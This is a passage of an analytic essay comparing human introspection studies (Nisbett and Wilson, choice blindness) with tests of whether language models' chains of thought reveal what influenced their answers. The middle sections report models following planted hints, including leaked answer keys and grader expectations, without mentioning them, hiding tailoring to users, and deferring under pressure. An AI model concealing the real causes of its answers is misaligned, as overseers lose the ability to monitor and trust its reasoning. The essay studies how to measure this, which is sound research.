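Newell and Shanks's main criticism concerns relevance. They develop Smith and Miller's argument that position was not the immediate cause of the choice. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, the shopper ends up with the rightmost pair. The shopper chose by comparing quality, so "quality" is an accurate explanation. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to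 say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people tended to examine the stockings from left to right. But if everyone had followed the proposed rule perfectly, they would all have chosen the last pair, and many didn't. Perhaps some people used another rule, or imagined small differences in quality. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually hold off on early items in favour of later ones. Since nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the stockings, we can't tell from the study whether they could have described the process.

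The argument also doesn't make their denials true. Replying to critics in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell give a counterfactual account of causation, in which one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that standard, position was a cause for any shopper who would have chosen a different pair if the order had changed. Such a shopper would be wrong to say that position had no effect, but may well be right to say "I didn't choose it for being on the right." The interviewer's question could have been about either the effect of position or the shopper's reasons.

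*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in a related way, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that introspection concerns only the process. This defence preserves people's ability to describe how they decided, but it concedes that they may not know why the process turned out as it did, which is often what people want to know when they ask for someone's reasons.

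Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is harder to explain this way. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups strongly denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

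Here the supposed influence was a feeling the students had while making their ratings, rather than the order in which they had looked at something. The result depends on the teacher's traits being the same in both versions. That assumption is reasonable for his appearance and accent, but his mannerisms may have been more pleasant when he acted warmly.

Choosing between identical stockings is also unlike most decisions, since there is no real difference in quality to report. People may be more accurate when they have a good reason for their choice. Later experimenters secretly swapped the item a person had chosen for one they had rejected, to check each person's stated reasons against a known change.

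### Reading a null result

A claim that people are unaware of an influence usually rests on a failure to find awareness. *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann's commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, points out that this makes the claim difficult to prove. If people report an influence, the question must have been good enough to detect their awareness, but if they don't, a sceptic can always say that they were aware and that a better question would have shown it.

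Small samples add to the problem. If a factor influenced 20 people and none of them reported it, the true share of such people who are willing and able to report the influence could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Shanks and Newell agree with two of their commentators that researchers in this field also have an incentive to miss awareness, because to claim unconscious influence they must show an effect on behaviour and find no sign in people's reports that they were aware of it.

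Null results create a similar difficulty when people report an influence that the experimenter can't find. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The extract's emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale between versions with and without the description. Yet 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

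They could all be right if the description had moved people in opposite directions. But the average would then have stayed level only if the other 14 percent had lost about six times as much impact per person as the 86 percent gained, which is unlikely. More plausibly, the study missed a small effect. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a sample this size would often fail to detect a true average gain of a third of a point. The experiment is good evidence that the description had no large effect, but weaker evidence that most of the readers were wrong to report an effect.

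Uhlmann argues that some evidence for unconscious influence doesn't depend on null results. People asked to give reasons for their attitudes go on to report different attitudes, behave less consistently with them and feel less satisfied with their choices. Newell and Shanks suggest that thinking about reasons brings new information to mind. Uhlmann replies that they offer no evidence of this, and that genuine new information shouldn't make people's behaviour less consistent with their attitudes. The findings suggest that people's stated reasons leave out part of what drives their attitudes, but they don't show how often people's explanations are false.

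Uhlmann also cites priming experiments, in which, for example, reading words about competition makes people behave more competitively. The effect weakens or reverses when people notice the words or suspect an influence, which suggests that it normally depends on people being unaware of it. Some of the best-known priming experiments have since failed to replicate, which weakens this evidence.

Uhlmann wants researchers to demonstrate awareness as rigorously as unawareness, without assuming either. Shanks and Newell reject the presumption that all decisions are unconscious until proven otherwise, and still treat conscious decision-making as the norm. But they concede that many tests of awareness measure knowledge that people may have constructed after deciding, and that even knowledge reported at the moment of choice may not have caused the choice. A participant who correctly names an influence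 may have inferred it from the choice, as an observer would.

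## Changing one input and rerunning the same model

An investigator can ask a language model a question, then add one sentence and ask again in a fresh conversation, without having to compare groups. If the answer changes, the added sentence is the likely cause, and the investigator can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In most studies the added sentence is a hint towards a wrong answer, and the test has four steps:

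1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

Most researchers apply step 4 to the chain of thought rather than to an explanation requested afterwards. They report the share of kept cases that mention the hint, often calling it the faithfulness rate. "Mention rate" is a more accurate name, since a chain of thought can mention a hint and still misdescribe its role. The rate also excludes questions on which the hint didn't change the model's answer, because step 3 discards them.

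Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted positional patterns in the example answers they showed to models, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but the models didn't mention the reason in their chains of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When further training made a model rely on hints more, it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

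An investigator can also start from the cause that the model names. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two small, older models whether a short text was positive or negative, and which single word had mattered most. They then blanked out that word and asked again. The smaller model's answer changed in only 12.4 percent of cases.

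The other 87.6 percent of explanations weren't necessarily false. Many texts contain several words that support the same answer, so removing one may not change it. When the researchers blanked out the words one at a time, removing even the most influential one changed the answer in only 34.2 percent of cases. A model that always named the most influential word would have scored about 34 percent, so that is the figure to compare with 12.4.

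### What repeated runs add to a group comparison

Models often answer the same question differently when it is rerun, so a single run with a hint and a single run without one can differ by chance. Suppose a model answers B to a question in 10 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 70 of 100 runs with a hint towards B. In 50 of those 70 runs, the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint.

If the hint pushed no run away from B, then about 10 of the 70 would have been B anyway and the hint moved the other 60. As with the lemonade poster, the totals don't identify which ones it moved:

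| | Moved by the hint | Would have answered B anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewest silent** | 20 mention it, 40 don't | 10 don't mention it |
| **Most silent** | 10 mention it, 50 don't | 10 mention it |

So 40 to 50 of the 60 moved runs are silent about their cause, or 67 to 83 percent. More generally, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of runs that answer B without and with the hint, and let s be the share of hinted runs that answer B without mentioning it. The silent share of the moved runs lies between these limits, cut off at 0 and 1:

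(s − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) and s / (p₁ − p₀)

The limits hold even if the hint drove some runs away from B. If it drove away all 10 that would otherwise have chosen B, it must have moved all 70 runs that did choose B, and 50 of 70 is 71 percent.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) introduces the term "causal recall" for how often a reader of the chain of thought detects the hint's influence, counting only answers that would not have occurred without the hint. For a reader who relies on explicit mentions, causal recall in this example is between 17 and 33 percent. The usual calculation would give 20 out of 70, or 29 percent, with no indication of uncertainty.

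Chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 60-point rise runs from about 49 to 71 points. With 1,000 runs of each kind, it would run from about 57 to 63. But more runs would not narrow the range of 67 to 83 percent, because they wouldn't show which answers the hint had changed. The investigator can narrow that range by choosing questions on which the model almost never answers B without the hint. If it never does, the hint moved every run that answers B, and the two limits are equal.

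Rerunning the same model is the main advantage over an experiment on people. All 200 runs use one model and one question, so differences between individuals can't affect the result. The investigator can also repeat the runs easily and choose questions that leave little doubt.

Using the same random numbers for each hinted run and its unhinted counterpart only partly controls for randomness, because once the two texts differ by a word, the same random number can select unrelated words in each. Making the software always pick the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but it tests only one of the responses the model could give to each question.

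Even with unlimited runs, the test covers only influences the investigator thought to add. It can show that the professor's opinion changed an answer, but not how, or what produced the model's original answer.

### Twelve models and six hints

In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, from nine developers or model families, on 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 exam subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young set the software to pick the most probable token.

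One hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, much as Nisbett and Wilson's stockings differed only in position. It changed 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main comparison because it added no text that could be mentioned in a model's output. The other five hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that contained them.

Two automatic graders then read the chains of thought. One, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said". If it found none, it passed the case to a panel of three other language models, which decided by majority.

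| Hint | Answers changed | Passed by Sonnet | Passed by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
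| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

With Sonnet as the judge, pass rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B varied even more between hints, passing in 24.2 percent of cases with the professor hint and 96.4 percent with the grading-system hint. The overall rate of 69.7 percent therefore depends on which hints changed the most answers. It would be 63 percent if all five hints counted equally.

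Young suggests that models admit to breaking rules more readily than to giving in to social pressure, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems. The wording of the hints could also explain the difference. For instance, the hint about unauthorised access included an explicit instruction to use the information, giving the model an obvious reason to discuss the hint.

Other studies found that the type of hint matters. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models mentioned hints written as equations far more often than hints that simply gave the answer. A model has to work through an equation, so the equation appears in its reasoning. Young also cites an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Mention rates for misleading hints may therefore be a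 poor guide to how often models acknowledge helpful ones.

The number of parameters a model uses for each token accounted for only 7 percent of the variation between models, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training.

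DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young offers three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a different version of the model, and a grader with looser criteria. Looser criteria could matter a great deal, as the disagreement between his own two graders shows.

### Why the graders disagree

The two graders read the same 10,276 chains of thought, but one failed 17 percent of them and the other 30 percent. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), reports that they agreed on 73.1 percent of the chains. Much of that agreement would occur by chance because both graders passed most chains, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Both graders failed 1,069 of the chains, about 10 percent, while 37 percent were failed by at least one grader.

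The gap was widest for the professor hint. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel passed a chain that Sonnet failed, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical example from Young, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase search passes this chain because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because it presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason for the answer.

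Young considers both readings defensible, and they are if they are taken as measures of different things, but Sonnet's is more useful for counting confabulations. The model chose another answer before the prompt included the professor's opinion, so a chain of thought that implies the chemistry independently led to B is probably misleading. Some of these chains may still be accurate, since the study ran each version of a question only once and an answer could have changed for other reasons.

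Sonnet was the more lenient of the two on the data-tag hint, counting a remark that option D best matched "the expected format" as an indirect reference to the tag. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a similarly generous rule, which counts a model as acknowledging a hint if it says it chose an option because it "seems to be the expected answer". A model could easily write that about an exam question with no hint. Graders could measure how often this happens by also reading chains of thought from unhinted runs.

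The choice of grader also affects which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two graders, which these figures contradict. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

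Nobody labelled the chains by hand, so the study can't show which grader made more mistakes. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of each chain, while the median chain from OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens long, or roughly 15,000 characters of English. If the model mentioned the hint only in the part that was cut, the panel couldn't detect it.

### Reasoning text and final answers

Reasoning models produce two texts, a chain of thought and a final answer to the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with the hint, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model had followed a hint:

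| | Final answer contains a hint word | Final answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning contains a hint word** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* reports average rates across models of about 87.5 percent for the reasoning and 28.6 percent for the final answer. The most extreme model was GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained a hint word in 93.0 percent of cases and whose final answers never did.

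The figure for the reasoning is probably too high. The search words included "consistent", "source", "evaluation" and "pattern", which often appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, especially when it runs to thousands of tokens. One hint only reordered the options, and each run showed a single order, so the model had no way to detect the reordering. The search still found a hint word in about 62 percent of those cases, and nearly all of these must be false alarms. The error is probably smaller for some of the other hints, because words such as "professor" are more distinctive.

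The experiment doesn't establish Young's interpretation of the gap, which is that models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. The instructions asked the models to select one option, not to explain their choice, and a short answer can leave out the professor for the same reason that it leaves out most of the reasoning. Young's later paper proposes a more benign explanation, that training which rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward mentioning the hint in them.

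An explanation requested afterwards is more relevant than either text for comparison with people, because Nisbett and Wilson's participants were answering a direct question. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, such explanations rarely credited the expert whose opinion had changed the answers. A researcher who studied only chains of thought could therefore overestimate how accurately models explain themselves when users ask for reasons.

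### Newer models and less obvious cues

A hint placed directly in a question is easy to notice and mention. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested subtler influences on 15 models with public weights. Some were among the largest available, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

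In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as from an email search. It may be a plain summary, or it may be source material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough. For all 15 models, the chain of thought included such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text came from the user. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points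 for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by no more than 7 points.

To exclude opinions that a model would have expressed anyway, Gema and colleagues counted an answer only if the same model had stayed noncommittal on the same scenario without the information. This control is sensible, but it doesn't show that the preference caused each answer. Every scenario appeared with two opposing preferences, so a model that picked a side at random would match the user's about half the time. Between 43 and 58 percent of the eligible answers matched, depending on the condition. Some of these matches may be coincidences, and in those cases the model made no decision to follow the user that its chain of thought could have reported.

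The choice of grader mattered here too. A second grader counted more stated decisions than the first for every model, but it confirmed the main differences between conditions.

Results like these are harder to get for the leading commercial models, because many of them show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, an outside investigator can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

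### Whether silence about a hint is a false explanation

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test because a chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They replaced the chain with dots and sampled many chains per question. They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through chains that never mentioned the hint.

The method, called causal mediation analysis, mixes parts of the hinted and unhinted runs. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought the model wrote for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint. If p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer, the two effects, averaged over questions, are:

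direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 10 percent when it reads the original question and chain. If the probability rises to 45 percent when the researchers remove the hint but keep the chain written with it, the indirect effect is 35 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. They found similar effects in several tests of two larger models. The chains that didn't mention the hint therefore helped determine the answers instead of only justifying answers that were already settled.

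However, as with the test that replaced the chain with dots, the chain can affect the answer without accurately describing its cause. A chain that contains an invented but persuasive argument for B will make B more likely even after the hint is removed.

Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They trained models to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counted a chain as faithful if forgetting at least one step changed the answer the model gave without a chain of thought. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed despite omitting the hint. But a chain can pass with only one influential step, even if the rest are irrelevant.

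Their own grader was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the hint mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It still matched the researchers' labels in 80 percent of cases. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16 percent of the chains mentioned the hint, and a grader that always answered "no" would have matched the labels in 84 percent of cases. The real grader would have reported mentions in about 14 percent of chains, which is close to the true total even though it got most individual mentions wrong. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

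Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought false. They fairly describe the hint test as a measure of whether a model's output mentions a known influence. In a count of confabulations, a chain of thought that omits the hint should remain unresolved unless it also contains a claim that the evidence contradicts.

But many of the failed chains in Young's data did mention the hint. Of the 2,034 answers that changed after the professor hint, both graders failed the chain in only 54 cases, or 3 percent. In 883 cases, or 43 percent, Sonnet judged that the chain presented the answer as the model's own conclusion, though nearly all of these chains named the professor. The argument about incomplete explanations doesn't cover them, because they had room to mention the professor and did so. An investigator could test these chains by running each question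 many times without the hint. If the model almost never reached the professor's answer on its own, the claim that it did so this time would very probably be false.

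## Swapping a choice and asking for reasons

Researchers can also test people's explanations by misleading them about what they chose. In a choice blindness experiment, a participant chooses one of two items, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other and asks why they chose it. Many participants give reasons for choosing the item they had rejected, without objecting.

The experimenter knows which item each person chose. If someone picks a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and says they chose her for her dark hair, the experimenter can tell that this person's explanation is false without comparing groups. But the experimenter doesn't know why the person preferred the blonde woman. If the stated reason fits both photographs, such as "she has a nice face", it may have been the real reason for the original choice, and the experimenter can't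 tell whether it was. Without a swap, the experimenter has no ground truth to check the stated reason against.

### How many swaps people notice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter hid a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used a card trick to slide participants the face they had not chosen. Participants picked it up and immediately explained their choice. They also explained three choices that the experimenter hadn't swapped.

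Excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick leaves 354 swaps. Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of these (13 percent) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Counting every correct pick, even by people who also picked unswapped faces, raised the total to at most 26 percent. If the researchers had asked only whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded just one extra detection.

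Someone who notices one swap watches for the next, so the researchers also recalculated the detection rate without the trials that followed a person's first detection. This lowered the rate further. Most swaps went unreported on every measure.

The detection rate also depends on the pictures, so there is no single human rate to compare with a model's. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent of those between sad faces.

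### Justifying real and swapped choices

In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which choices were real scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) searched more thoroughly for differences, using explanations from another 80 people. After removing detected swaps and unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some participants gave brief answers of about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to talk for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

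The researchers compared the two sets on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns and variety of vocabulary. Only two differences were statistically significant, both in the longer explanations. People justifying real choices used more nouns (8.9 against 7.8 percent of words) and more positive adjectives (4.7 against 3.7 percent). Neither difference is significant after correcting for the number of measures, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers report about 50 tests, so chance alone would produce two or three results this strong.

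Johansson and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a null result, but they found more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations using the same word counts, so their methods were not simply too crude to detect differences.

Even a perfect resemblance would be weak evidence that both kinds of explanation come from the same process. The 2006 paper cites research in which software using similar word counts could tell lies from truths only 60 to 65 percent of the time, while untrained people did no better than chance. Lies and honest answers are worded much alike despite their very different origins, and the same could be true of reasons that participants invent and reasons they remember.

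### The same design with annotators and language models

Wu (2026) applied the design to both people and language models in *Aligning to Illusions*, a small single-author preprint. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI-written replies and chose the better reply in each pair, a job that AI companies rely on to train their models. For four of the pairs, the page for giving a reason showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

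Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9.0 percent. Wu's 95 percent confidence interval is about 6 to 14 percent, but it treats the swaps as independent. The 18 objections came from only 11 people, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Wu then had language models sort the other 182 justifications three ways, according to which reply each one described:

| Category | What the participant wrote | Number | Share of swaps |
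|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | An objection that this wasn't the reply they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| **Recall** | A reason that matches the reply they chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| **Accepted** | A reason that matches the reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| **Generic** | A reason that fits either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one "accepted" case, a participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, and the participant praised it for stating that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun, a claim that was not in the reply they had chosen.

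Only the 42 accepted cases are good candidates for confabulation. The "recall" justifications may be true accounts of the original choice, and the generic ones are unresolved. The 91 percent that Wu emphasises is therefore the rate at which people failed to object, much higher than the rate at which they gave a demonstrably false reason. In some of the 42 cases, people may also have thought the page was asking what was good about the reply in front of them, and answered that question correctly.

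The count of 42 also depends on the raters. A second group of language models rechecked only the accepted category and moved 13 cases out of it, so this check couldn't add cases that the first raters had wrongly placed elsewhere. Wu reports checking all the labels manually, but also says that human validation of a subset would strengthen confidence in them.

In the other half of the study, Wu asked fifteen models to compare 200 pairs of replies. After a model chose one and gave its reasons, Wu responded as if it had chosen the other, for example with "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

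In a further test, Wu had the models first answer with only a letter and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring, but DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still detected nearly every swap. The letter also stayed in the conversation, so a model that only matched text could still have spotted the contradiction.

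DeepSeek-R1 may have been deferring to the user, which is easier when it hasn't already given reasons that deferring would contradict. Models can be deferential. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4 percent of trials. But models that almost always corrected the false attribution also gave in to this pressure, so a general tendency to defer can't fully explain the results.

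### Whether the human and model results are comparable

In Wu's figures, people let 91 percent of swaps pass, while the worst model accepted 33 percent. The two tests differed in ways that favour the models, so this gap may overstate how much easier people are to fool.

The models could reread both replies, their own choice, and usually their reasons for it, while the people saw one reply and had to remember the rest. The models could therefore spot the error mostly by reading, as Wu recognises in discussing a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions.

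Wu also showed people the wrong text, with no letter to check it against, whereas the models saw the right texts and a message naming the wrong letter. The scoring also differed. A person who wrote "Good response. I like it" counted towards the 91 percent, although that remark fits either reply. If we count only the accepted category, the human rate is 21 percent, within the models' range.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick with it. When told that the answer came from another model, it changed its mind about as often (33.2 percent of the time) as when it couldn't see the answer (31.3 percent). Telling a model "you chose this" could therefore affect what it does next, apart from any effect on its record of what it chose.

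A human test closer to the one given to models would leave both replies and the person's written reasons on the page, then name the wrong letter. Most people would presumably notice. Giving models an equivalent of the human test is harder. An experimenter could edit the conversation so that the model's first answer names the other option, but the model has no memory of the original answer outside that text. It could suspect the edit only by judging that it wouldn't have made that choice. A person can still remember the face they chose after the photographs are swapped, and a choice blindness experiment tests whether they use that memory.

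The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so even a well-matched comparison would say little about newer ones.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

In a commentary on the 2006 analysis, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that participants might notice a mismatch but not want to tell the experimenter. If they then invented a reason, they would be lying, not confabulating. Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were utterly surprised to learn about the swaps. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers had also described a hypothetical swap to participants who hadn't reported any, and 84 percent said they would have noticed it. People who had noticed the real swaps and kept quiet would be unlikely to say this.

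Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found evidence that people often notice a swap without saying so, at least when the task is done on a computer. They swapped eight of 30 choices and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They then told participants that some choices had been swapped and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet.

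| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 percent of the swaps they didn't report. The figures for the two experiments differ greatly, and the lower one comes from the experiment with faces, which more closely resembles the 2005 study.

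Participants also made errors in both directions on the picking task. In the face experiment, they wrongly picked about 9 percent of the unswapped pairs and failed to pick nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud. If the same error rates apply to the unreported swaps, people noticed about 32 of the 68, or 47 percent. A correct pick also doesn't prove that someone noticed the swap at the time, since they could have worked it out later from memory.

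Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If these accounts are accurate, a standard choice blindness study would have counted those eight as confabulating when they were only playing along.

Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and in the face experiment even after swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had found a similar widening in 2023 but attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. The widening shows that something about the swap registered, but not whether the person was conscious of it.

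Someone who sees the wrong picture on a computer can also assume they pressed the wrong key, an explanation that is less natural when an experimenter has just handed them a photograph. Grassi and colleagues accept that people may stay silent for different reasons in the two settings, but they see no reason why only people on computers would notice a swap and not mention it.

A reluctance to complain can't account for every failure to track an outcome. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through a wrong movement, so they were complaining by mistake. This makes it more plausible that people sometimes really do miss a swap, but it doesn't show how many of the silent participants in earlier studies had missed one.

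### From swapped choices to ordinary explanations

People readily explain choices they didn't make, so perhaps they invent explanations for their real choices too. The 2005 paper calls this a "radical reading" of its results. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, argues that people understand themselves using the same interpretative mechanisms they use to understand others.

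Even if Vogel is right, ordinary explanations could still be mostly true. Participants might explain a choice by looking at the photograph and working out what they like about it, which can produce a false explanation after a swap. But a smile that appeals to someone now probably also appealed to them a few seconds ago, so when there is no swap, this method will often produce a true explanation, which would be faithful without being grounded.

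People also miss swaps most easily when they care least about the choice. Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported more swaps when they had been more confident, and some of the explanations suggested that participants had changed their minds. Someone who barely preferred one picture may come to prefer the other on a second look, and then explain that new preference truthfully. Wu found a similar pattern in models, which accepted false attributions more often when their original preference was weak.

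Moore and Haggard objected that choosing between strangers' faces is unimportant. Johansson and colleagues replied by describing a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their choice after a secret swap. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 percent of swaps.

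Johansson and colleagues conclude only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They say the method is neutral on whether introspection in general is confabulated.

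## Comparing stated priorities with the choices made

A choice blindness experiment can only show that a stated reason is false. An investigator who has seen someone make many choices can also test whether a stated reason is true, by inferring from the pattern what mattered and comparing that with the person's own account.

The usual task is a long series of choices between two options that differ on several attributes, such as flats that differ in size, rent and distance from a station. The investigator assumes that each attribute has a weight, and that people tend to pick the option with the higher total value, or utility:

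U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₖvₖ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is the option's position on attribute i, from 0 for the lowest value in the task to 1 for the highest, and wᵢ is the weight. Since nobody chooses with perfect consistency, the investigator typically assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where β is larger for more consistent people. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict the choices, and the investigator correlates them with the weights the person states.

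Suppose the flats range from 40 to 80 square metres, from £800 to £1,600 a month, and from 0 to 20 minutes' walk from the station:

| | Size | Rent | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat A** | 70 m² (0.75) | £1,400 (0.75) | 5 min (0.25) |
| **Flat B** | 50 m² (0.25) | £1,000 (0.25) | 15 min (0.75) |
| **Weights fitted to many choices** | 50 | −100 | −20 |
| **Weights the person states** | 80 | −60 | −40 |

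Although the two sets of weights are highly correlated (0.91), the person named size as the most important attribute when it was really rent. The fitted weights give flat A a utility of −42.5 and flat B −27.5, so they predict a choice of B, while the stated weights predict A.

A high correlation can also come from general knowledge of what people prefer. A stranger who knew only that people like space and dislike rent and long walks might guess weights of 100, −100 and −100, and would score 0.85. A correlation therefore means little without an outside observer's score to compare it with.

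### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies of this kind, with 1,144 people after exclusions. In three of them, 723 people each made 100 choices between options with nine attributes. Two of these three used hypothetical rental homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

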